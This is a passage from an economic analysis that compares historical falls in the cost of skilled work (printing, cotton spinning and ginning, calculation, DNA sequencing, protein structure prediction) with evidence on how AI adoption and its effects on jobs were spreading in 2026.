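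Epoch AI is one research organisation, and 11 tasks are too few to say much about other workplaces. Even so, it is striking that much newer models fell short here, although the models in the MIT survey produced acceptable answers 60% of the time. The difference is probably due largely to how self-contained the tasks were. Brand and Burnham (2026) had already made this point about GDPval and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. They expect higher scores to accompany more useful AI, but say that even high scores would not imply that AI can do a whole digital job.

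Epoch AI now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work. It removed the task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. If Epoch AI continues to remove tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing the test even as its staff hand more of their work to AI.

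## Earlier technologies that made skilled work cheap

Epoch AI ran its tests in the autumn of 2026, far too recently to show what happens to specialists, or anyone else, once expert work becomes cheap. Printing presses, spinning machines and computers have been in use long enough to show such effects.

To compare such cases, it helps to know what the skilled task cost before and after, how long the fall took, what the earlier trend was, who did the work afterwards, and how long the wider effects took. The earlier trend is usually the hardest to establish, because few people recorded what a task cost before a machine drew attention to it.

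### Copying a book

A scribe could copy about 3,000 words a day, so copying a Bible took 136 days. In 1483, the Ripoli Press in Florence charged three florins to print each section of a translation of Plato and produced 1,025 copies. A scribe might have charged one florin for one copy of the same section. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* cites an estimate, based on the Ripoli figures, that the cost of a copy fell 341-fold.

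That estimate assumes a full print run. The three florins mostly paid for setting up and running the press, so for a single reader, printing would have cost about three times as much as hiring the scribe. For 100 readers, it would have been about 33 times cheaper. A book's price also covered things like binding, transport and the printer's profit, which the press did little to reduce.

Book prices fell much less than 341-fold. In LSE Business Review, Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold report that they fell by 2.4% a year for over a hundred years after Gutenberg, or 1.7% after adjusting for differences in content and format. Over a century, those rates amount to 11-fold and 6-fold falls. Competition also lowered prices, which fell by 25% in a city when one more printing firm set up there. Conversable Economist's *What Did Gutenberg's Printing Press Actually Change* (2019) reports that the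 price of 200 pages fell from weeks of wages to much less than a day's.

The change was faster in some places. Dutch book prices fell about five-fold between the early 1470s and 1485, but there are no earlier Dutch prices to compare them with. England has earlier prices, but only 32 are from before 1450, and they are for manuscripts of varying size and quality. They seem to include another steep fall around 1350, perhaps because paper was replacing parchment. The press looks like a discontinuity if the earlier trend is measured from after that fall, but if the trend includes the fall, printed books may only have continued a decline that began with paper. AI Impacts therefore does not call the steep fall in book prices a discontinuity.

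The change in output is clearer. The number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it. This is a change of slope, but the data can't show how abrupt it was, because each figure is a total for the preceding century. The manuscript estimates also depend on large corrections for where and when copies survived.

Printers took over the copying, working for profit-seeking firms outside craft guild rules. Some highly educated people benefited from the change. Before printing, the median professor at an Italian university earned about as much as a skilled worker. Professors' pay rose sharply after printing spread through Italy in the 1460s and 1470s, most of all in scientific fields. Dittmar and Seabold attribute the rise to a larger market for ideas, in which universities and states competed for talent.

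The Reformation, the best-known social effect of printing, began roughly two generations after the press was introduced. Martin Luther circulated his 95 theses in 1517, and Protestant ideas then spread more in cities where several printers had been competing. Most early printed books were in Latin, and it took until the late 1500s for both popular and scholarly books to appear in everyday languages.

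### Spinning cotton

Before spinning was mechanized, a spinner drew out and twisted one thread at a time. Edward Baines wrote in an 1835 history, excerpted in *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning*, that wheels turned all day in thousands of cottages and still could not keep up with the weavers or the merchants.

Samuel Crompton's mule, invented in 1779, spun many threads at once. Harold Catling, a historian of the machine, estimated the hours of labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton by different methods.

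| Method | Approximate date | Operative hours per 100 lb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand spinning in India | 18th century | Over 50,000 |
| Crompton's mule | 1780 | 2,000 |
| Mule with 100 spindles | 1790 | 1,000 |
| Power-assisted mule | 1795 | 300 |
| Self-acting mule | 1825 | 135 |

The first step may look so large partly because it compares an English machine with an Indian wheel, and Baines says the English wheel was much better. Later improvements cut the time from 2,000 hours to 135, a 15-fold gain. If an English spinner with a wheel needed fewer than about 30,000 hours, those improvements saved proportionally more labour than the original invention did.

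Maw (2021), in *After the great inventions*, argues that historians have overstated the gain from replacing hand spinning, and that larger gains came later, as machines got bigger and faster and needed fewer workers. Early spinning mules had 20 or 30 spindles, but mules with 400 to 600 were common by the 1830s.

The machines also improved unevenly. Labour per pound halved in the 1780s, then fell by 70% in about five years as mills began to drive mules with water or steam. At the 1780s rate, that second fall would have taken about 12 years longer, though the dates are too approximate to put much weight on this figure. Over the next thirty years, labour per pound fell by less than 3% a year.

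Spinning moved from cottages to factories. The self-acting mule performed motions that had required a skilled spinner, but mills kept spinners on to mind the machines. In the 1830s, a spinner in charge of two mules had four to six helpers, and by the 1880s no more than two. Employment still grew because people bought much more cotton. British cotton mills had about 220,000 workers in 1835 and 504,000 in 1885, while the number of spindles grew about fivefold.

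The most sudden harm fell on people whose task was not the first to get cheaper. Cheap yarn at first meant more work for weavers at home. Power looms arrived roughly a generation after the spinning machines, and each could outproduce 10 to 20 handweavers, according to Knowable Magazine. In two Lancashire towns, handloom weavers' family earnings halved in the five years from 1814, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), who use the cotton workers to argue that automation does not always raise wages. Someone following only the cost of spinning could not have predicted when weavers' pay would collapse.

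### Separating cotton from its seeds

*The Disaster of Innovation*, an article for history teachers, gives the usual account of Eli Whitney's cotton gin, patented in 1794: workers had needed hours to clean a pound of cotton by hand, and the gin could clean more than 50 pounds a day. For someone working ten hours a day, that is at least a tenfold gain.

By the 1790s most planters already used a foot-powered roller gin rather than cleaning cotton by hand, and some large planters had a self-feeding machine that Joseph Eve introduced in 1788. People had used rollers to squeeze out the seeds since at least the fifth century. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* compares Whitney's gin with these machines and estimates that it was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day. Output per person had been growing by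 about 4% a year, so a person using Whitney's gin cleaned roughly 1.5 to 2.7 times as much cotton as the trend predicted.

The records may be even worse than this suggests. AI Impacts relied on second- and third-hand claims from the 1700s. In those data, the foot gin and Eve's gin each look more than a thousand years early, but missing records of earlier machines could easily explain that.

Output per person also leaves out quality. Whitney's gin damaged the fibre, and textile makers complained, but it could handle short-staple cotton, which was easier to grow but hard to clean. Most plantations had one within five years, yet foot gins remained in use into the 1860s, which suggests that Whitney's gin was much better for some planters and worse for others.

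Enslaved people did much of the ginning before and after Whitney's gin, but the work came to require less skill. Angela Lakwete, the historian whose book AI Impacts mainly relies on, writes that good foot ginners were the most valuable men a planter owned or hired. Eve's gin had already allowed planters to replace them with ordinary workers, but it was expensive and unreliable. Many more planters could use Whitney's gin in place of the foot gin.

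The Eli Whitney Museum's *The Cotton Gin and Its Legacies* links the boom in cotton growing after the gin to a massive increase in slavery, the expulsion of Native Americans from their land and, eventually, the Civil War. Those effects took decades. The gin's contribution to the boom is harder to determine, because US cotton production was already growing rapidly before 1793 and continued on a similar path. AI Impacts takes this as evidence against a large fall in the cost of ginning. But the gin could still have had a large effect, because without a better gin, a shortage of skilled ginners might have ended the earlier growth.

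### Doing sums

Until the 1940s, a "computer" was usually a person who did arithmetic for a living. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) traces the cost of this work from pencil and paper to the desktop machines of 2006. Its unit of work is the amount of calculation one person does by hand in a second, if adding two five-digit numbers takes seven seconds. A million units is therefore about 278 hours of a clerk's work.

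| Period | Speed of a typical machine (by hand = 1) | Cost of 278 clerk-hours of calculation, in 2006 dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | 1 | $458 |
| Late 19th century | 6 | $146 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | $92 |
| 1940–1949 | 1,670 | $26 |
| 1950–1959 | 118,000 | 76 cents |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million | 3 cents |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion | About a seven-billionth of a dollar |

(Nordhaus's own table gives $76.40 for the 1950s. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the growth rates in the next table imply 76 cents.)

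Before the Second World War, computing productivity grew by about 3% a year, close to the average for the whole economy. The cost of computing then fell by about 31% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 47% a year after that. Nordhaus searched for when the trend broke and found that 1944 fitted best, though the data could not distinguish it from neighbouring years. The fall from $92 to 76 cents took about 35 years, but would have taken about 160 at 3% a year. The pre-war data are crude, but a two- or three-fold error would hardly affect a break this large.

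This was a lasting change of slope, unlike the jump in the earlier beam example. Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended the measurements in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* and found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

Machines had been changing clerks' work for decades before the break. In 1909 the Burroughs company, which made adding machines, published a comparison in which a clerk with a machine took a minute and a half to do addition that took nine minutes without one. Factories made about 780,000 calculating machines over the next decade, and clerks operated them. Skill at calculation still had some value when electronic machines first arrived. The US Army chose six women to program ENIAC, its first electronic computer, and all six had computed artillery tables by hand.

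The economy took much longer to change. Computers, software and office equipment made up only 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. Nordhaus argues that even extremely fast progress can't add much to total welfare while this equipment is such a small part of the economy. The price of calculation broke from its trend in the 1940s, but by this reasoning the change became important for the whole economy only late in the century.

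These costs cover the machines and their operation, but not software or anything else a user needs to get an answer. The full cost in 2006 of a task that took a clerk 278 hours in 1900 was more than a seven-billionth of a dollar, because somebody still had to decide what to calculate and enter the numbers.

### Reading a genome

DNA sequencing is working out the order of the chemical letters, or bases, in a stretch of DNA. Thousands of specialists spent thirteen years on the first human genome. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of sequencing at the centres it funds. Kris Wetterstrand and Jonathan LoTempio describe the tracking method in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

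Until October 2007, the cost of sequencing a genome fell by about 35% a year. The table projects that rate forward and compares the result with actual costs.

| Date | Cost of a genome | Old trend | Years early |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2001 | $95 million | | |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | | |
| October 2008 | $343,000 | $4.7 million | 6 |
| October 2011 | $7,743 | $1.3 million | 12 |
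| January 2015 | $3,970 | $326,000 | 10 |
| May 2022 | $562 | $14,400 | 8 |

In the four years after October 2007, the cost fell more than 900-fold, or by 82% a year. Progress then became slower than it had been before the break, and by 2022 the gap between the actual cost and the old trend had shrunk by a third. A forecaster in 2011 who expected the new rate to last would have been badly wrong. The 12-year lead over the old trend also depends on where that trend begins. The cost had been falling by only 27% a year since mid-2004, and against that slower trend the 2011 cost was about 18 years early.

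The break came when the centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments in parallel. NHGRI's charts show that sequencing then began to improve much faster than Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years.

The cost of raw sequence fell 26-fold in the first six months, but the cost of a genome fell only about five-fold. The new machines read fragments of 75 to 150 bases, down from 500 to 600. Short fragments are harder to place, so the institute assumed that a useful genome required reading each base about 30 times instead of 6. Tracking only the cost of raw sequence would have overstated the fall in the cost of a genome by a factor of five.

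Even the cost of a genome is only part of the cost of the expert work. It includes labour, chemicals, machines and initial data processing, but not assessing quality or interpreting the results. Wetterstrand and LoTempio describe the $1,000 genome as a $1,000 alignment, because scientists have to compare the DNA fragments with a reference genome that somebody else paid for. A tumour sample may also need each base to be read more than 90 times.

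The institute paid twelve centres to do the sequencing in 2000 and three from 2008 to 2015. In the year to October 2011, the centres produced about 2,600 times as much sequence as they had four years earlier, on a slightly smaller budget. As costs fell, the institute took on different kinds of project. By 2009 most of the DNA its centres sequenced was human, and in 2011 it set up a programme to find the causes of rare inherited diseases. Studies of common diseases, which need tens of thousands of people's genomes, became its main sequencing work from 2015. Those uses arrived within a decade, which is fast compared with printing, but they are still research, and better treatments take longer.

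### Finding the shape of a protein

A protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. A structural biologist might spend months or years finding that shape experimentally, by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them. People in the field often estimate that one structure costs around $100,000.

Every two years, researchers enter programs in a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. On the hardest proteins, the best program scored around 40 out of 100 in 2016, just under 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. The 2018 winner was AlphaFold and the 2020 winner was AlphaFold 2, both made by Google DeepMind. At the slow rate of progress in the decade before 2016, programs would have taken decades longer to reach AlphaFold 2's score, but at the rate from 2016 to 2018 they would have taken only about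 a year longer.

The price of a prediction then fell to almost nothing. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute released about 350,000 predicted structures free online in 2021 and more than 200 million in 2022. A biologist who needs only a rough shape can look one up in seconds. Someone designing a drug may still need an experiment, because the predictions are less reliable for flexible parts of a protein, for the effects of mutations, and for how the shape changes when another molecule binds to it. How far the cost of expert work fell therefore depended on the quality required.

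Structural biologists still add roughly 14,000 experimental structures a year to the main public archive, about the same as before AlphaFold 2. Many use a prediction as a starting point for interpreting their X-ray data, which saves time on a task that used to hold up the whole project. The steady total doesn't show how much AlphaFold 2 changed their work, since they may have moved on to harder proteins that take just as long. Any effect on medicine will take longer to judge, because a new drug typically takes a decade or more to develop and test.

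### Old technology in a new use

Levinthal (1998), in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change*, offers a reason why a technology can seem to change suddenly even when engineers remember only gradual improvement. Levinthal borrows the idea of speciation from evolutionary biology. Members of a species that settle in a new environment face different pressures and may become a new species, without any dramatic mutation when they move. The equivalent in technology is applying an existing technology to a new use.

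The new use may favour qualities that earlier users didn't care about. It may also have much more funding, which speeds up development. The resulting technology can then spread to other uses, including ones where it replaces whatever people used before.

Levinthal's example is wireless communication. In the late 1880s Heinrich Hertz built a device that produced electromagnetic waves with sparks, and a loop of wire that detected them. Hertz was testing a theory of physics, so the signal only had to cross a room. In the 1890s Guglielmo Marconi used the same basic method to send Morse code. Navies and shipping companies would pay to reach ships at sea, which couldn't be connected by telegraph cable, so range now mattered most.

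Carrying a voice by radio required a steady wave instead of bursts of sparks. Engineers developed new transmitters, and the vacuum tube proved especially useful. The telephone company AT&T paid for much of the work on tubes because it wanted to amplify long-distance calls on ordinary wires. Broadcasting in the 1920s and mobile phones later in the century used the accumulated technology, and each brought new demands and customers.

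Wireless was a complete break for a ship's captain, because messages at sea went from impossible to routine. It changed little by other measures. For example, AI Impacts thinks radio probably caused no jump in the speed of messages, since telegraph cables were already fast.

In Levinthal's account, moving a technology to a new use also changes how it develops afterwards, so the move is more than a threshold crossing. If this account explains a sudden fall in the cost of skilled work, the technology should have existed before the fall, and its new users should have had different demands or more money than its earlier users.

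Electronic calculation is a good example. The first machines of the 1940s used relays from telephone exchanges and vacuum tubes from radio. Until then, almost all commercial calculators had been office adding machines. Wartime governments needed artillery tables and weapon designs quickly, and could pay for them. The typical machine of the 1940s was about 94 times as fast as that of the preceding four decades, but the cost of a calculation fell less than four-fold, as one would expect when customers cared more about speed than price. Costs fell sharply in the next decade, as companies began selling computers to businesses, where computers eventually replaced adding machines.

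DNA sequencing fits Levinthal's account less well, because the new machines used a different method from the old ones and did much the same job in the same centres. The account still explains part of what happened. Short fragments would have been a poor way to assemble the first human genome, but once scientists had a reference genome to compare them with, cheap short fragments became more useful than long ones. NHGRI collected data on some of the new machines before its centres used them in production. These machines had therefore been improving for a while before they appeared in the cost figures, which made the break look more sudden than it was.

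### The six cases together

| Task | Size and speed of the fall | Earlier trend | Who did the work afterwards | Wider effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying books | Printing up to 341 times cheaper per copy; prices down 6- to 11-fold in a century | Too few prices to tell | Printers | Reformation, about 70 years later |
| Spinning cotton | Labour down 15-fold in 45 years after the first mule | Unclear for English hand spinning | Factory spinners and their helpers | Weavers' pay collapsed about 35 years later |
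| Ginning cotton | Output per person 1.5 to 2.7 times the trend within a few years | About 4% a year, on poor data | Less skilled workers, many of them enslaved | Decades, and hard to separate from earlier growth |
| Calculating | About 120-fold in 35 years, then faster | About 3% a year | Clerks with machines, then programmers | Large only late in the century |
| Sequencing DNA | Over 900-fold in four years | 35% a year | A few large centres at first | New kinds of research within a decade |
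| Finding protein shapes | Predictions nearly free within two years; experiments much less affected | Slow until 2016, then fast | Software, with biologists doing the harder cases | Too early to judge |

Only calculation and sequencing have both a clear break and a cost series long enough to show what followed. The cost of calculation kept falling at its faster rate for decades, while the cost of sequencing fell extraordinarily fast for four years before the decline slowed. Nobody could have distinguished the two patterns using only the first year or two of data. When an expert cost falls 20-fold in a year, as it did for sequencing, there is therefore no strong historical reason to expect the rapid decline either to last or to slow within a few years.

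In the older cases, the largest social effects came decades after the machine was introduced, even when the cost of the task fell quickly. They often reached people, such as weavers and professors, who were not the specialists whose task had become cheap. But the delay did not make every effect gradual, since a family whose income halves in five years experiences a sudden change regardless of what happened in the previous thirty.

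These six cases are famous because something dramatic happened, and the trends that AI Impacts chose have the same bias. A fairer sample would include machines like the arithmometer and the barrel gin. The arithmometer, a calculator patented in 1820, was as big as an upright piano, and its makers had produced only about 500 by 1865. Nordhaus tried to use a version of it and gave up after an hour without completing an addition. The barrel gin used animal or water power to clean cotton but barely raised the output of the people feeding it.

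Popular accounts of famous cases tend to compare a new machine with the crudest earlier method. For example, some compare Whitney's cotton gin with removing seeds by hand and leave out the roller gins that came in between. This omission can make decades of progress look like a single jump.

The same selection affects what the cases suggest about society. All four of the older technologies eventually had large effects, but we would not be discussing them if they hadn't. They are therefore much better evidence of how long large effects take to arrive than of how often making a task cheaper leads to them.

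## Why use spreads slowly after a cost falls

The cost of calculation broke from its trend in the 1940s, but computers became important to the whole economy only decades later. Part of the delay came from slow diffusion, the spread of a technology among its potential users. Economists have two main models of why people take years to switch to a method that already costs less.

### Learning from neighbours or waiting for the price

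In the 1930s, American farmers began to replace ordinary seed corn with hybrid seed. It yielded roughly 15 to 20% more per acre, but farmers had to buy it again every year. In a 1957 paper on hybrid corn, the economist Zvi Griliches showed that its share of each state's corn acreage followed an S-shaped curve called the logistic:

share using it = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is time in years, K is the ceiling, a sets the date and b sets the speed. The share in use follows this curve if it grows at a yearly rate of b × share × (1 − share ÷ K), as it would if people took up a technology after meeting somebody who had it. Growth is slow at first because few farmers have a neighbour to copy, and slows again towards the end because few are left to persuade. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4 ÷ b years. In Iowa b was about 1, so this took a little over four years. Alabama started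 more than a decade later and switched about half as fast.

Contact with salesmen and neighbours did help hybrid seed spread. The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed Iowa farmers and found that they had usually heard about the seed from salesmen but had more often been persuaded by neighbours. Griliches, though, attributed most of the differences between states to profit. Seed companies had to breed hybrids for each region and started where they could sell the most, and farmers switched faster where they gained more per acre. Alabama's farmers were late partly because nobody had yet bred seed for them.

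The economic historian Paul David proposed a different mechanism in a 1966 study of mechanical reapers in the American Midwest. A reaper cost the same on a small farm as on a large one, so it was worth buying only for farmers with enough grain to cut. David estimated that the break-even area fell from about 46 acres to about 35 in the mid-1850s, as reapers got cheaper relative to harvest wages. In this threshold model, each user adopts once the cost is low enough for them, so use can spread slowly even if nobody is ignorant or cautious.

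Alan Olmstead later objected that farmers could share or hire a reaper, so small farms could have used one too. AI users rarely have to buy a machine either, because they can use AI free, by subscription or by paying for each use. Small users are more likely to be kept out by the time it takes to learn the tool and set up checks on its work, which is about the same however little they use it.

An S-shaped curve is consistent with both models. If the cost falls steadily, the few people who value the task most start using the technology first, followed by the large middle group and then those who value it least. The models differ on what happens after a sudden price cut. Use can jump if people were only waiting for a lower price, but if they still have to hear about the technology and learn to use it, the cut mostly makes later growth faster.

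### The same fall at different prices

In the earlier beam example, every builder could avoid the calculation for the same $300, so nearly all of them switched together. Suppose instead that users' break-even costs vary. A user's break-even cost is the highest expert cost at which getting the task done this way is worth it. Let these costs be log-normal around $100, with a standard deviation of half a factor of ten, so that about two thirds of users have a break-even cost between $32 and $316. Then:

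share for whom use pays = 1 − Φ((log₁₀ cost − 2) ÷ 0.5)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table also assumes that everyone who would gain from use is already a user before each overnight fall in cost, and that afterwards a fifth of the remaining gap between the number of users and the number who would gain closes each year.

| Overnight fall in cost | Use pays for, before | Use pays for, after | Actual use after one year | Actual use after five years |
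| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 to $1,000 | Almost 0% | 2% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| $1,000 to $100 | 2% | 50% | 12% | 34% |
| $100 to $10 | 50% | 98% | 60% | 82% |

All three falls are tenfold, so if the earlier trend were the same, each would put the cost the same number of years ahead of it. The first saves $9,000 a task but matters to almost nobody, while the second saves $900 and makes the tool worthwhile for nearly half of all possible users. Even after the second fall, use climbs from 2% to 12% in a year, so someone who tracked only use might never guess that the cost had dropped overnight.

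The speed of a smooth fall also affects how long price limits use. If the cost falls by 15% a year, it takes about 18 years to pass the break-even points of the middle 80% of users. If it fell 13-fold a year, as the price of running a given AI ability has, it would take about 14 months, and after that price would no longer limit use. Expert cost can't fall that fast for long while checking stays expensive, but when a technology gets cheap this quickly, people will probably take longer to start using it than the price takes to fall.

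### How long people have taken in the past

Factories took about forty years to make good use of electric motors. Paul David's 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, describes this delay. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity then rose sharply.

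A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, with belts running down to each machine. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel. The larger gain came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory designed by people who understood the new layout, and owners whose old buildings still worked had little reason to build one soon. Electricity also got much cheaper over the decades this change took, so some of the delay came from waiting for the price to fall.

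French cotton mills also took decades to use new machines well. In *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, Réka Juhász, Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer collected records of French plants from the early nineteenth century. Machine spinning moved workers from their homes into factories, and nobody yet knew how best to run a spinning factory. Productivity at first varied widely between mills. It grew over the following decades mainly because the worst mills disappeared and new ones copied better ways of organising the work. Metalworking and paper-making, which already had large workshops, didn't show the same pattern when they got new machines. Even a cotton mill that adopted the machines early still had to learn how to organise the work around them.

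Delays are even longer across countries. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in 2010 that countries had adopted 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. The average covers 166 countries, many of them poor, so it is a poor guide to how soon a law firm in Chicago would adopt a new technology. But it shows how long a working technology can go unused where people lack the money, skills or infrastructure for it.

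### The case that AI will spread like earlier technologies

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology*, apply this history to AI. They are computer scientists, and by "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal. Their argument that AI's effects will be gradual has roughly five premises:

1. A better AI method does little until somebody builds useful products with it.
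2. Benchmarks measure progress in methods, so a rising score doesn't show that useful products exist.
3. Where mistakes are dangerous, people won't rely on a product until it has a long record of working safely.
4. Even with a good product, people and organisations need time to change how they work.
5. Large economic and social effects come only from widespread use.

If all five hold, fast progress in the laboratory still leaves the effects spread over decades.

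The first premise is the easiest to accept. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example for each stage. Large language models are a method, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals who make simple apps with it are early adopters. In the last stage, adaptation, software might become so easy to make that everyone has their own. The slides also describe a big gap between models and products. Epoch AI's trial of models on its own staff's tasks also fits the second premise, because the models with the best benchmark scores still failed to meet its standard for employees.

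To support the third premise, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. After that, a hospital will want to test the next program on its own patients first, and testing can take years no matter how good the program is. But much expert work isn't like this. If a market report is flawed, someone is embarrassed and the firm finds out within weeks.

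The history of motors and mills supports the fourth premise. The fifth is the most likely to fail, for reasons that have little to do with the average firm's speed of adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis doesn't depend on AI progress being slow. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people, and suggest that readers whom GPT-5 won over may not have understood the thesis. By the same reasoning, fast and consequential use of AI would refute the thesis, but the much stronger models of 2026 don't.

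### What could make AI different

A factory owner in 1900 had to put up a building to get the full benefit of electric motors, but software doesn't require one. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* compares a new AI ability to a light switch, because users can have it on the day of its release without buying equipment. This removes one cause of delay, but users still have to learn how to organise the work, which is what held back French mills. Brookings also lists privacy, security, liability and missing data as causes of delay. It found little correlation between the jobs where AI could save time and those where people were using Anthropic's Claude, which suggests that access isn't the main obstacle.

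A few users can also cause a large effect. In the worked example, use is worthwhile for only 2% of people at $1,000, but because break-even costs are log-normal, that 2% accounts for about a fifth of the total value that everyone puts on the task. Some effects need even fewer users, since one laboratory can discover a drug and one criminal group can attack thousands of companies that have never used AI. Premise 5 fails in such cases. Adoption surveys would also give almost no warning of them, because a drug laboratory counts as one firm.

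AI might also speed up its own adoption. Connecting a tool to a company's records, rewriting procedures and training staff are expert tasks, and if AI makes them cheaper, the delay shrinks. If half of the remaining gap in the example closed each year instead of a fifth, use would reach 26% one year after the fall from $1,000 to $100, rather than 12%, and more than 48% after five years. Whether adoption speeds up this much depends on what people are waiting for. AI can write a training manual overnight, but an insurer that wants three years of claims data will still have to wait for it.

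In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. This seems logically right. We would expect slow early use from a normal technology and also from one that later takes over most expert work, because an S-shaped adoption curve starts off flat in both cases.

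### Use of AI in late 2026

Survey estimates of how many people use AI vary widely, largely because the surveys count different things. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the bureau's latest figure. Gallup asks employees (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) looks at payments, and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares several surveys for the Federal Reserve.

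| Who or what counts | Date | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | Late 2026 | 25% | Lichtenberg |
| US businesses that paid for an AI product | September 2026 | Over 50% | St. Louis Fed |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | Third quarter of 2026 | 53% | Kemp |
| US employees who use AI at work daily | Third quarter of 2026 | 16% | Kemp |
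| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia that use AI | Published early 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US workers whose employer uses AI | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |

The gap between 25% and 78% can be explained partly by how surveys weight firms. Allen reports that firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, and these firms use AI the most. A survey that counts every firm equally will therefore find much less use than one that weights firms by number of employees. Executives may also feel some pressure to say that their firm uses AI.

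The Census survey is the best of these for following businesses over time, though its wording keeps changing. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the survey found 3.7% of businesses using AI in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then stopped asking only about AI used "in producing goods or services" and asked about any business function, which raised the figure to about 18% without a jump in actual use. Since October 2026, following an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", as *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes. Nobody knows yet how that wording has affected the answers.

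If the share of US businesses using AI follows a logistic curve through 18% in December 2025 and 25% a year later, with a ceiling of 100%, its growth rate, b, is about 0.4 a year, less than half the rate for hybrid corn in Iowa. Half of businesses would then use AI by mid-2029 and 90% by late 2034. This forecast is weak because it relies on two points and a guessed ceiling, but businesses' own forecasts have been too low. The latest figure was 2.3 percentage points above what they had predicted six months earlier.

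AI use varies a lot by business size and industry. Willison calculates that by October 2026, 41% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% of those with five to nine. Lichtenberg puts the share above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

The number of people using AI is a poor measure of how much they use it. Gallup found that 8% of employees used AI daily in mid-2025. That share had doubled in a little over a year, growing much faster than the number of businesses using AI. But the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 57% of the businesses using AI did so in three or fewer functions, such as marketing or IT.

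In the Census data that Tabarrok discusses, 64% of businesses that had adopted AI had changed nothing about the business in order to use it, 15% had trained staff and 15% had built new workflows. Adoption is evidently easy, as expected under the software objection, but most of these businesses, like the factories that bought a motor and kept the shafts, haven't reorganised around the new technology.

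### Jobs

Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. Executives expected AI to cut their firms' employment by 0.7% over the next three, while employees expected a 0.5% rise. In the Census survey of late 2025 and early 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their headcount, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that businesses that used AI in more functions, and spent more on changing their operations, were more likely to report cuts. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if reorganising the work matters more than having the tool.

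Layoffs may be a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg, but such a count leaves out jobs that companies never advertise. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a Cleveland Fed commentary, Kaymak (2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, though they aren't losing jobs faster than others. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) likewise suggest that AI's effects may be showing up as slower hiring.

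The evidence on young workers conflicts. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found from payroll records up to September 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers' employment had held steady. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), from the Census Bureau, reports that new graduates in the most exposed subjects were initially 5 percentage points less likely to have a job and earned 13% less. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

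These findings can all be true. A computer science graduate who works in a shop earns less but isn't unemployed, and a problem in a few subjects can be hidden by an average over all graduates. Still, a collapse in graduate hiring across the economy would surely have shown up in Fairlie and Wu's data.

### Has the mix of jobs changed unusually fast?

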